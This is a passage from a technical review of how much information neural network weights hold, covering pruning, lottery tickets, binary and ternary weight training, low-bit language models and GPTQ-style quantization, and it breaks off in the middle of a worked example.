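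Between the smallest and the largest network, the number of weights N grows about 520-fold and the compressed file about 420-fold, so file size grows almost linearly, as N to the power 0.97. This would be strong evidence of near-linear scaling if the four networks had learned the same task, but the larger networks learned a much harder one. MNIST has 60,000 training images with ten possible labels, so its labels contain at most about 200,000 bits. ImageNet's 1.2 million labels contain at most about 12 million bits. If a network stores more information when its task is harder, the fraction left after compression can stay constant just because the larger networks were given harder tasks.

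Comparing networks on the same task avoids this problem, but the two pairs give different results. LeNet-5 has 1.6 times as many weights as LeNet-300-100, and its compressed file is also 1.6 times as large. VGG-16 has 2.3 times as many weights as AlexNet, but its compressed file is only 1.6 times as large, which would mean that compressed size grows as N to the power 0.6, where N is the number of weights. VGG-16 is also more accurate than AlexNet, so even this pair does not hold performance constant.

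### Oversized layers

The difference between AlexNet and VGG-16 comes from their fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. The earlier layers are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters over the image and use the same few weights at every position. AlexNet's layers compress very differently:

| AlexNet layer | Weights | Share kept after pruning | Bits per original weight |
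|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 35,000 | 84% | 6.6 |
| Convolutional 2 | 307,000 | 38% | 3.0 |
| Convolutional 3 | 885,000 | 35% | 2.7 |
| Convolutional 4 | 663,000 | 37% | 2.9 |
| Convolutional 5 | 442,000 | 37% | 3.0 |
| Fully connected 1 | 38 million | 9% | 0.8 |
| Fully connected 2 | 17 million | 9% | 0.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 million | 25% | 1.9 |

The convolutional layers contain 4% of the weights but do nearly 90% of the arithmetic, and they take about 2.9 bits per weight after compression. If the whole network compressed only as much as these layers, it would shrink 11-fold instead of 35-fold. The first convolutional layer is the most sensitive to pruning. Han and colleagues suspect it has less redundancy because its input, the image, has only three channels, one for each color.

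According to the published percentages for each layer, AlexNet's 59 million fully connected weights and VGG-16's 124 million each compress to about 50 million bits. Most of VGG-16's additional weights are in a layer that connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 units. Pruning keeps 4% of that layer's weights, or about 4 million, and 9% of the 38 million weights in AlexNet's corresponding layer, or about 3.4 million. So VGG-16's additional fully connected weights added almost nothing that the task required.

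The compressed size of the convolutional layers, by contrast, grows almost in proportion to their number of weights. VGG-16 has about six times as many convolutional weights as AlexNet, and they take up about five times as many bits after compression. The roughly constant ratio across the four networks is therefore an average over these layers and others whose compressed size hardly grows.

Some of the redundancy comes from the images. In the first layer of LeNet-300-100, which has one weight per unit for each pixel, the weights that survive pruning form bands that correspond to the middle of the picture. MNIST digits are centered and the margins are nearly always blank, so the margins provide almost no signal for training the weights attached to them.

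Later designs omitted the large fully connected layers. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that has no fully connected layers and matches AlexNet with 1.25 million weights, reaching a top-1 accuracy of 57.5% against AlexNet's 57.2%. Many of its filters cover a single pixel position, which takes a ninth of the weights of a three-by-three filter, and narrow layers reduce the number of inputs to the remaining larger filters. Uncompressed, at 32 bits per weight, SqueezeNet takes up 4.8 MB, less than AlexNet after Deep Compression.

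Iandola and colleagues then applied Deep Compression to SqueezeNet. Pruning kept about a third of the weights, and the final file was 0.47 MB, or about 3.0 bits per original weight. This is close to the 2.9 bits for AlexNet's convolutional layers, so much of the 35-fold reduction in AlexNet was due to its wasteful design. The compressed AlexNet is also almost 15 times as large as the compressed SqueezeNet, which has the same accuracy, so the three stages of compression left AlexNet far larger than necessary.

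*Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a result similar to SqueezeNet's for the classifier GoogLeNet, which matches the accuracy of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, with 53 MB of weights instead of 575 MB. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on pruning and found that it generally helps less than switching to a better architecture, and that it helps inefficient architectures the most.

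This makes it risky to compare pruning ratios across networks, as the ImageNet results show:

| Network | Weights | Share kept | Weights kept | Top-1 accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.25 million | 34% | 0.42 million | 57.5% |
| ResNet-50 | about 25 million | 20% | about 5 million | 76.5% |
| AlexNet | 61 million | 11% | 6.7 million | 57.2% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 7.5% | 10.3 million | 68.7% |

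The share falls steadily with network size, as it would if capacity grew sublinearly. Fitting s(N) = k × N^(−g) would give g of about 0.3. But ResNet-50 is more accurate than AlexNet and VGG-16 despite being much smaller, so the networks differ in both how many weights they have and how well they use them. The largest networks in the table are also the older designs with large fully connected layers.

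The results also come from different training recipes. Blalock and colleagues found 195 combinations of dataset and architecture in the 81 papers they reviewed. The most common, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22, and more than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other. Blalock and colleagues concluded that the literature could not show which method was best. That literature is even less suited to detecting a small exponent across network sizes.

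### Information in the pattern of surviving weights

The compressed AlexNet uses about 8.2 bits for each of its 6.7 million surviving weights. After Huffman coding, each entry in the file averages 4 bits for the value and 3.2 bits for the position, and the extra zeros probably account for most of the remaining storage. Across the four networks, positions take up roughly half of the storage.

In *No Free Prune*, Kumar and colleagues add the learned part of this information to their effective parameter count. They measure it as the mutual information between the pattern of surviving weights and the training data, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

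If someone chooses the pattern at random before training, the file still has to record it, but its mutual information with the data is zero. If the data determine the pattern completely, the mutual information equals the number of bits needed to describe the pattern. With a density of p, that number is at most

p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

bits per original weight. For AlexNet, with a density of 11%, this is half a bit per original weight, or about 30 million bits in total. The real figure must be lower, because the pattern also depends on the random starting weights.

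Kumar and colleagues derive their count from a theorem about networks that fit noisy data. If some training labels contain random errors and a network fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its outputs must correlate with the errors in that dataset. A smooth function chosen without looking at the data has almost no such correlation. Using the data to choose the function can create a correlation, but its size is limited by how much information the choice contains about the data. A network's choice consists of its pattern and its surviving weights, so their combined information limits how smoothly it can fit the noise.

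Kumar and colleagues also tested whether pruning patterns found through training increase a network's capacity to memorize, using small networks and noisy data, including random points with random yes-or-no labels. At the same density, networks whose patterns came from repeated training and pruning memorized more of the data than networks pruned before training, whether at random or by one of three specialized methods. This fits the theory, but it does not measure the information in the patterns. They used the ability to memorize as a substitute because mutual information is practical to calculate only for very small networks. Their theorem does not cover language models that see each piece of text only once, because such models do not fit their training data below the noise level.

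Blalock and colleagues found that sparse networks tend to outperform dense ones with the same number of weights, which fits this account because a dense network has no pattern to choose. However, the pattern's contribution per surviving weight grows slowly as the density falls, from at most 4.7 bits at a density of 10% to at most 11.4 bits at 0.1%. If the density falls as a power of N, the pattern contributes only an extra factor of about log N, which is too little to turn sublinear growth into linear growth.

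### Lottery tickets

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) introduced the original form of the hypothesis, in which the small network still needs training. Frankle and Carbin train a network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and train again, repeating this over several rounds. If the resulting small network matches the full one, they call it a winning ticket.

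On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets with 10 to 20% of the original weights or fewer. One MNIST network with 266,000 weights reached its best validation loss 38% sooner when pruned to 21% of its size, and it still matched the original network's performance at 3.6%. The winning tickets depended on their original starting values. When the same connections were given new random starting values, accuracy began to fall at 21% of the weights, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets.

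Gale and colleagues repeated the procedure on larger tasks, using ResNet-50 and their translation model, and could not reproduce the result. Retraining the pruned structure from scratch always performed worse than pruning during training, and the gap grew with the share of weights deleted.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, improved the method by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from 0.1% to 7% of the way through training, rather than to their values before training. Small networks left after deleting 70 to 80% of ResNet-50's weights then matched the full network on ImageNet. For the compact SqueezeNet, they could delete only 50%. They attribute the improvement to stability, meaning that a small network trained from this later point ends up close to the full network's solution and reaches nearly the same solution again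 when the order of the training images changes.

The correction weakens the case that most weights were never needed. Finding the ticket requires training the full network at least once, and the rewound weights have already had some training alongside the weights that pruning later deletes. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) discusses the interpretation that a ticket retrains to a solution similar to that of the network it came from. If so, the pattern of surviving weights contains some information about the trained network.

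Kumar and colleagues give the same explanation for why methods that choose the pattern before training have done badly. Searching every possible small network would not avoid the problem, because testing each one on the data puts information about the data into the final choice. Finding tickets quickly is still difficult, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems.

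Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that a dense network trains well because it contains more possible winning tickets. If so, the extra weights help training reach a solution even though the final network does not need them to store it. A larger network could then learn a task more reliably without using more capacity, and many of its weights could be pruned.

### What accuracy hides

Nearly all of these studies evaluate a pruned network by its overall accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined which images networks classify differently after compression. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each level of compression. They flagged a test image if the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the 30 uncompressed ones. They also used a statistical test to find classes whose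 change in accuracy differed from the average change.

| Compression | Top-1 accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images flagged (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
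| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Part of this effect is noise. The statistical test wrongly flags about one class in 20, so about 50 classes would appear affected even if compression did nothing. Storing the weights in 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it produces 58 affected classes and about 2,000 flagged images. Subtracting those 2,000 images gives a better estimate of the damage from 90% pruning, about 3,000 images or 6% of the test set. The 637 classes affected by 90% pruning are far more than chance would produce.

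The flagged images are hard even for uncompressed networks, which label only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the flagged images required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Both figures were 9% for the other images. So pruning removes some of the network's memory of rare or ambiguous cases, and a few of the lost answers may have been errors in the data that the full network had memorized.

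Han and colleagues reported only overall error for Deep Compression, so their networks, stored at less than one bit per weight, may have lost some of this knowledge without any change in that error. The damage also depends on how much of the network the task uses. On CIFAR-10, Hooker and colleagues flagged only 2% of the test images after pruning 90% of the weights, and they suspect that the remaining weights were enough for ten classes of small images.

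## Networks trained with one-bit and three-valued weights

Pruning and rounding a finished network tests weights that were trained at full precision. A stricter test restricts each weight to −1 or +1 during training. N such weights hold at most N bits, so if they do a task as well as N ordinary weights, the task needs no more than about N bits. It may need far fewer, and the early successes came from networks with far more weights than their tasks required.

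### Training weights that can only flip

Gradient descent works through tiny changes, and a weight that must be −1 or +1 cannot change by a tiny amount. Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), in *BinaryConnect*, solved this by keeping a real-valued copy w of every weight. The network computes only with the sign of the copy, which is +1 if w is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Each training step has three parts:

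1. Take the sign of every copy and run a batch of examples through the network with those signs.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the binary weights.
3. Subtract that gradient, multiplied by the step size, from the real-valued copies, and cut off any copy that leaves the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a copy is 0.02, so the network uses +1. If the gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, each step lowers the copy by 0.005. After four steps the copy is 0 and the network still uses +1. The fifth step lowers it to −0.005, and the weight flips to −1. The cutoff in the third part keeps copies from drifting far from zero, where further changes would not affect the sign.

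The third part uses the straight-through estimate, which ignores the sign function and applies the binary weight's gradient directly to the copy. Strictly, this is the wrong gradient. The sign function is flat except at zero, so a small change in the copy almost never changes the loss, and the true gradient is zero.

Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, explain why this works by considering a random version of the rounding, in which a copy of 0.2 becomes +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. The average is 0.2, so the binary value equals the copy plus noise that averages zero. Most of the noise cancels when a unit adds up many such terms, so training can proceed almost as if the network had used the copies themselves. This argument needs wide layers, because noise cancels better over a thousand inputs than over ten. Wide networks may therefore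 tolerate binary weights partly because they are easier to train this way, not only because they have spare capacity.

The real-valued copies of the weights can be discarded after training, leaving only the signs, the biases and a few normalization constants. For a network with 14 million weights, this reduces weight storage from 56 MB at 32 bits to 1.75 MB. Training saves no memory because it needs both versions of every weight.

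### The first binary image classifiers

Courbariaux and colleagues tested BinaryConnect on MNIST, on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN, a collection of about 600,000 photographed digits from house numbers. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, then limited the activations to −1 and +1 as well. They built two versions in different software, listed in the table as A and B. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified. Its last two rows follow from the published layer sizes and the number of training images.

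| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.30% | 10.64% | 2.44% |
| BinaryConnect (binary weights) | 1.29% | 9.90% | 2.30% |
| Binarized Neural Network A | 1.40% | 10.15% | 2.53% |
| Binarized Neural Network B | 0.96% | 11.40% | 2.80% |
| Weights in the BinaryConnect network | 2.9 million | 14 million | 3.5 million |
| Bits in the training labels, at most | 0.2 million | 0.17 million | 2.0 million |

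BinaryConnect matched or slightly beat full precision on all three tasks. Its most impressive figure, an error of 8.27% on CIFAR-10, does not belong in this comparison because that version used real-valued weights for the test and rounded them at random only during training.

The CIFAR-10 network had 14 million bits, enough to store every training label 84 times. The MNIST network took up 364 kB, 15 times what its training labels require. Han and colleagues had compressed a smaller MNIST network to 27 kB with an error of 1.58%, only slightly worse than the one-bit network's, so the one-bit network was far larger than MNIST required. SVHN's labels leave a smaller margin, but a network that learns what digits look like does not need to memorize all 600,000 of them.

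On CIFAR-10, BinaryConnect lowered the error on new images but clearly raised the loss on the training images. Courbariaux and colleagues interpret this as regularization, meaning that the restriction keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. But a network's storage capacity is how much of its training data it can hold, and by that measure the binary network did worse.

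The cause of the 0.96% error on MNIST is hard to identify. Hubara and colleagues attribute the difference between 1.40% and 0.96% to width, since version A had 2,048 units per layer (about 10 million weights) and version B had 4,096 (about 37 million). However, *Binarized Neural Networks* also mentions that only the wider network used dropout, which switches off random units during training. In the BinaryConnect experiments, dropout alone reduced a full-precision network's error from 1.30% to 1.01%.

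### The gap on ImageNet

A harder task revealed more of the cost. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, trained binary networks on ImageNet. They also gave each filter a scale α, so that it approximates its real-valued weights W by α times a list B of signs. The squared error of this approximation is

α²n − 2α(W · B) + W · W

where n is the number of weights and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Choosing B as the signs of W makes the middle term as large as possible, and the best α is then the average size of the weights. For the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.7, α is 0.4 and the approximation is 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4.

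The scale adds only one number per filter, but it raised AlexNet's top-1 accuracy from 35.4% with BinaryConnect to 56.8%. When Rastegari and colleagues learned the scale as a separate parameter during training, accuracy was only 46.2%. All of these networks have one bit per weight, so the 21-point gap between the best and the worst reflects the training method rather than the capacity of binary weights.

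| Network | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3% | 65.5% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |

Binary weights did not reduce AlexNet's accuracy, but they reduced ResNet-18's by 8.5 points. Most of AlexNet's weights are in oversized fully connected layers, which ResNet-18, with about 12 million weights, does not have. AlexNet's result is also less remarkable because its 61 million one-bit weights take up 7.6 MB, slightly more than the 6.9 MB that Deep Compression needed for the same network.

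Making the activations binary as well lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by a further 9.6 points. This additional loss comes from limiting how much information can pass between layers, not how much the weights can store. Many early papers reduced the precision of weights and activations together, so their results are a poor guide to the information in weights.

Hubara and colleagues found that when they trained networks with binary weights and activations on ImageNet, the training error did not get close to zero and stayed near the validation error. The networks were therefore no longer overfitting, and the restriction to binary values made them too weak for this task. The group reported a top-1 accuracy of 41.8% for their method on AlexNet, whereas Rastegari and colleagues had measured 27.9% for it.

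*A Review of Recent Advances of Binary Neural Networks for Edge Computing* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes later designs that superseded these numbers. Bi-Real Net added connections that carry real-valued activations past each binary step. MeliusNet, also fully binary, matched MobileNet-v1, a popular compact classifier, in size, amount of computation and accuracy. This is better evidence for binary weights than the AlexNet results are, because compact full-precision networks have little redundancy to remove.

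### How many binary weights replace one ordinary weight

A designer can add weights to a binary network that performs worse than an ordinary one. If the number of binary weights needed to match one ordinary weight is the same at every network size, binary networks support linear growth.

*Loss-aware Binarization of Deep Networks* (2016) comes closest to such a test, with an experiment on SVHN. It varies the width of the convolutional layers, from 16 to 128 filters in the first layer, and trains every size both at full precision and with BinaryConnect. The weight counts below are derived from the published design.

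| Filters | Weights | Error, full precision | Error, binary weights | Gap in points | Gap relative to full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 million | 2.74% | 3.20% | 0.46 | 17% |
| 32 | 3.4 million | 2.59% | 2.78% | 0.19 | 7% |
| 64 | 6.4 million | 2.28% | 2.45% | 0.17 | 8% |
| 128 | 14.0 million | 2.15% | 2.32% | 0.17 | 8% |

*Loss-aware Binarization of Deep Networks* attributes the shrinking gap in error between binary and full-precision weights to larger networks having more capacity than they need. But the gap shrinks only with the first doubling in network size. After that, binary weights raise the error by about the same proportion.

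Judging by the errors in the table, roughly two binary weights replace one full-precision weight at every size. The binary network with 14 million weights does about as well as the full-precision one with 6.4 million. The binary network with 6.4 million does better than the full-precision one with 3.4 million, and the binary one with 3.4 million nearly matches the full-precision one with 2.2 million. The ratio of two is close to the 2.4 for a single perceptron storing random labels. The agreement may be luck, because a gap of 0.17 points is only 44 of the 26,000 test images and the networks differ less than sevenfold in size.

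Networks with binary activations need many more weights. Making every layer S times as wide multiplies the number of weights by S², as *ReBNet* (2017) points out, because each connection joins two layers that have both grown. *WRPN* (2017) widened ResNet-34 on ImageNet with binary weights and activations:

| Width | Binary weights per original weight | Gap to full precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 points |
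| 2 | 4 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 9 | 1.2 points |

At triple width, the network stores nine bits for every original weight, so it is about 3.5 times smaller than the 32-bit original instead of the advertised 32 times. In *Widening and Squeezing* (2020), a binary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 also needed triple width to match full precision almost exactly. Width helped more than depth, since a double-width ResNet-20 beat the much deeper ResNet-110 with fewer parameters.

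However, widening every layer by the same factor uses more weights than necessary. *Searching for Accurate Binary Neural Architectures* (2019) describes a binary version of VGG-Small, a compact classifier, that was still less accurate than the original at four times the width. A search that chose a separate width for each layer found a more accurate binary network with about a quarter of the memory. The number of binary weights needed to replace each full-precision weight therefore depends on how well the network's design suits binary weights, and any measured value is an upper limit.

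### From binary to ternary language models

Hubara and colleagues found that binary weights greatly reduced the accuracy of recurrent networks, the standard language models of the time. One small model had a perplexity of 220 with 2-bit weights, 100 with 4-bit weights and 97 at full precision. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per word, so lower is better.

Adding zero as a third value helped. BitNet b1.58, a 2024 design from Microsoft, uses −1, 0 and +1. Its name refers to log2(3) ≈ 1.585, the number of bits needed to choose among three equally likely values. The rule, as described in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (Veldanda, 2026), is to divide each weight by α, the average size of the weights in its matrix, round to the nearest whole number and limit the result to the range from −1 to 1. In the earlier example, α is 0.4, so after multiplying the results by α, the weights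 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.7 become 0.4, 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.12 because −0.1 now becomes 0 instead of −0.4. Training still keeps real-valued copies and uses the straight-through estimate.

Several groups then trained ternary language models at scale:

- The main BitNet model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with ternary weights from the start.
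- Spectra is a series of nine ternary models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, also ternary from the start. According to Veldanda, a follow-up study found that ternary models gain more from additional training data than from additional parameters.
- ParetoQ compares 1-bit to 4-bit training for models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. The best low-bit models spent about 90% of their training at full precision and only then switched. Models with 2 bits or fewer also needed more training data before they stopped improving.

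Researchers disagree about how much performance such models lose. The BitNet papers report little or no drop, while *Scaling Laws for Precision* found a substantial one below about 6 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to method. The studies with poor results often left out techniques such as a separate scale for each small block of weights, and both sides mostly measured the loss instead of testing what the models could do.

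### Equal memory instead of equal parameters

Maskey and colleagues instead compared models at a fixed memory size. They trained three models that each fit in about 7.8 GB, using 150 billion tokens for each. Their 1-bit format allows two values in each weight matrix. An algorithm chooses these values after the first 1,000 training steps, which run at 16 bits, and they then stay fixed. Every block of 64 weights also has a 16-bit scale, so the format actually uses 1.25 bits per weight. The word table and the output layer stay at 16 bits.

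| | 4 billion weights, 16-bit | 12 billion weights, 4-bit | 31 billion weights, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per weight | 38 | 13 | 5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval Instruct (programming) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 50.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |

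Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit model on all twelve benchmarks, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on nine. So most of the 16 bits in an ordinary weight contribute little, and the same memory is more useful as additional weights. The gain from going from 4 bits to 1 is much smaller. The 1-bit model has 2.6 times as many weights as the 4-bit model but scores similarly on most benchmarks.

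The experiment does not measure what a model loses by using 1-bit weights, because Maskey and colleagues did not train a 31-billion-weight model at 16 bits for comparison. They also trained every model on the same amount of data, which left the largest with only five tokens per weight. That model may have had a lot of unused capacity, in which case more training data would have helped it most. The 16-bit model is also a weak baseline, since random guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question, would already score 25.

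Showing how capacity grows would require repeating the comparison at several memory sizes. Maskey and colleagues' fitted formula assumes that each bit depth has the same value at every size, so it can't show whether that value changes.

### When the baseline decides the result

Whether a low-bit network matches an ordinary one depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. Veldanda re-examined a published result in which Atome-LM, a ternary model with about 60,000 parameters, beat a full-precision model of the same size by 22% in perplexity. Atome-LM combines three ways of processing text, while the full-precision model was a transformer, the standard design for language models.

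Veldanda trained 98 tiny models on simple children's stories, using the same recipe for all of them and three random starting points for most settings. Five full-precision transformers had almost the same number of parameters but ranged from one wide layer to six narrow ones. After 16 million bytes of text, their losses ranged from 2.84 to 3.48. The ternary Atome-LM's loss was 3.29, which is 5% lower than that of the worst full-precision transformer and 16% higher than that of the best.

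The ranking of the shapes also changed with the amount of training. The single wide layer was the best transformer after 16 million bytes but the worst of the three that Veldanda trained on 130 million. A fair baseline therefore requires a search over shapes at every training length, which few studies of low-bit networks report. Comparisons of parameter efficiency across model sizes have the same problem, because the effect of a badly shaped baseline at one size can be mistaken for a change in efficiency.

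Veldanda also measured how much ternary weights raise the loss compared with full precision in the same design:

| Design | After 16 million bytes | After 130 million bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one wide layer | 21% | 5% |
| Atome-LM | 17% | 20% |
| Simple recurrent model | 25% | 28% |

With longer training, the transformer's ternary penalty fell to a quarter of its earlier size. If the weights had lacked capacity, the penalty should have grown, because there was more to store, so most of the early penalty must have come from slower learning. The other designs did not recover like this, but they had reached a much lower loss by then, so they may have been using more of their capacity. Veldanda mentions two more explanations, that the transformers kept 11 to 22% of their parameters at full precision and that the ternary runs used a step size chosen for full-precision training. All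 of these results come from one tiny parameter count, so they cannot show how the penalty changes with model size.

### Converting a trained model

Many recent low-bit models are made by rounding the weights of a finished 16-bit model and training it further so that it adapts to the rounding. This conversion only has to find a good ternary network near a solution that full-precision training has already reached, whereas training in low precision from the start has to find one through the straight-through estimate alone.

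The nearby solution can still be hard to reach. In *Bit-by-Bit*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that going directly to 2 bits causes sudden spikes in the loss, and that rounding errors build up from layer to layer. They instead lower the precision in stages, from 8 bits to 4 and then to 2. Reducing both the weights and activations of Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to 2 bits in this way raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 7.72. This is a considerable increase in loss, 0.34 nats per token, although other methods with the same amount of training did worse.

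Converting a full-precision model to ternary weights may also involve more than small adjustments. Veldanda trained models at full precision for 90% of the run and in ternary for the last 10%, and compared them with models that were ternary throughout. With an ordinary step size in the last phase, the converted models' loss was 7 to 15% higher than that of the fully ternary models, but with a step size 30 times as large, it was 2 to 5% lower. The benefit of such a large step suggests that the last phase produces substantially new weights instead of refining the old ones.

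The most capable model of this kind is probably Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, which PrismML converted from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. According to the company's September 2026 announcement, *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, the model uses 1.76 bits per weight, including scales, and takes up 5.9 GB instead of about 54 GB. In PrismML's own tests, it averages 83.9 points across six groups of benchmarks, compared with 85.4 for the original.

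| Benchmarks | Ternary Bonsai 2 27B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| Mathematics | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Coding | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Using tools | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 84.0 | 86.7 |
| Images | 78.6 | 81.6 |

The ternary version misses 16.1 points on the benchmark average and the original misses 14.6, so it makes about 10% more errors, though the loss looks small in the average scores. Its score is close to the older Qwen3.6 27B's 83.6, so conversion cancels most of the improvement between the two Qwen versions. Scores fall most on knowledge and image benchmarks and hardly change on mathematics, perhaps because the mathematics benchmarks are nearly too easy for both models.

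The first Bonsai 27B, released two months earlier, kept 95%. The loss fell from 5% to under 2% between the two releases, though both models have ternary weights and the same number of parameters. Much of the first model's loss must therefore have come from the conversion method or the model it was converted from, not from a limit on what ternary weights can store.

### The information in a ternary weight

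A ternary weight holds at most 1.585 bits, and it reaches this maximum only if −1, 0 and +1 are equally common. If a share z of the weights is zero and the two signs are equally common, the average information per weight, its entropy, is

H = z × log2(1/z) + (1 − z) × log2(2/(1 − z))

Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, counted the zeros in 29 released ternary models. Zeros made up as much as 51.5% of a model's weights. The table gives the share of zeros in some of these models and the entropy calculated with the formula above.

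| Model | Zeros | Entropy per weight |
|---|---|---|
| BitNet, 2 billion parameters | 42.2% | 1.56 bits |
| Spectra, 99 million | 41.0% | 1.57 bits |
| Spectra, 3.9 billion | 38.7% | 1.58 bits |
| ParetoQ, 125 million | 41.1% | 1.57 bits |
| ParetoQ, 1.5 billion | 47.1% | 1.53 bits |
| Bonsai 27B (first version) | 29.7% | 1.58 bits |
| CAT-Q conversion of Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5% | 1.48 bits |

The real information content is therefore below 1.585 bits per weight in these models, but only by 6% in the most extreme case and by less than 2% in BitNet. It is even lower if the weights are correlated, since the formula treats them as independent.

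Georganas and colleagues use the zeros to shrink the files. The usual format packs five ternary weights into one byte, since their 243 possible combinations fit within a byte's 256 values. With the block sizes in common use, this takes 1.625 bits per weight. Their format uses one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and a second bit for the sign of each non-zero weight. This takes 2 − z bits per weight on average, where z is the fraction of weights that are zero. Their format is smaller whenever more than 37.5% of the weights are zero, as in 26 of the 29 models. For the CAT-Q model it takes 1.485 bits per weight, almost exactly the entropy.

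This format also shows that a ternary network is a pruned binary network. In the CAT-Q model, the pattern of zeros accounts for about 1 bit per weight and the signs for 0.49 bits, so most of the information is in the choice of which connections to keep.

BitNet's rounding rule automatically produces many zeros, so these do not prove that a network has little to store. The rule sets every weight whose magnitude is less than half the average to zero. That is 31% of the weights if the real-valued weights follow a normal distribution, and 39% if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero. The second figure is close to the share of zeros in many of the models.

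The entropy per weight also changes little with size. It rises by less than 1% as Spectra's models grow 39-fold, and falls by 2.5% as ParetoQ's grow 12-fold. The total entropy of ParetoQ's models therefore grows almost linearly, as N to the power 0.99. But entropy measures how many bits it takes to write down the weights, and some of those bits may come from the random starting values rather than the training data.

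## Compressing language models after training

Most low-bit language models on home computers were made by rounding the weights of 16-bit models after training. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that the website Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 such files in GGUF, a popular format. Ollama, a program for running models locally, downloads 4-bit versions of several well-known models by default. Rounding needs little or no further training, so researchers have tested it on models with up to 176 billion parameters, far larger than most groups could afford to retrain.

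### Rounding with a shared scale

In plain rounding, the largest weight in a group determines the spacing Δ for all the others. In a 4-bit group whose largest weight is 0.7, Δ is 0.1 and a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1. If the group also contained a weight of 2.1, Δ would be 0.3 and the 0.14 would become 0.

Language models contain a few such outliers, and small groups help by limiting how many other weights each outlier harms. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) reduced the group size from 1,024 weights to 64. The extra scales add about a quarter of a bit per weight, but in 4-bit Pythia models the smaller groups raised accuracy almost as much as a fifth bit would have.

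### How GPTQ corrects the remaining weights

A unit adds up its weighted inputs, so a rounding error in one weight can cancel an error in another. Plain rounding doesn't make use of this because it treats every weight separately. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) does, and so rounds more accurately. The method runs 128 random passages of web text through the trained model and records the inputs that reach each layer. It then rounds the weights one at a time, adjusting the remaining unrounded weights after each step to keep the layer's outputs as close as possible to the originals.

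If GPTQ rounds weight w_i to r_i, it changes every unrounded weight w_j by

−(w_i − r_i) × (H⁻¹)_ji / (H⁻¹)_ii

The matrix H has one entry for each pair of inputs, equal to their product summed over the recorded data, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork's 1992 pruning method, makes the same kind of correction after deleting a weight.

With only two weights, the formula simplifies. GPTQ rounds the first weight and adds to the second

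(w_1 − r_1) × (sum of x_1 × x_2) / (sum of x_2²)

Suppose the weights are 0.34 and 0.23, Δ is 0.1, and the recorded inputs are the pairs (2, 2) and (1, 2).

1. The first weight goes from 0.34 to 0.3, a loss of 0.04.
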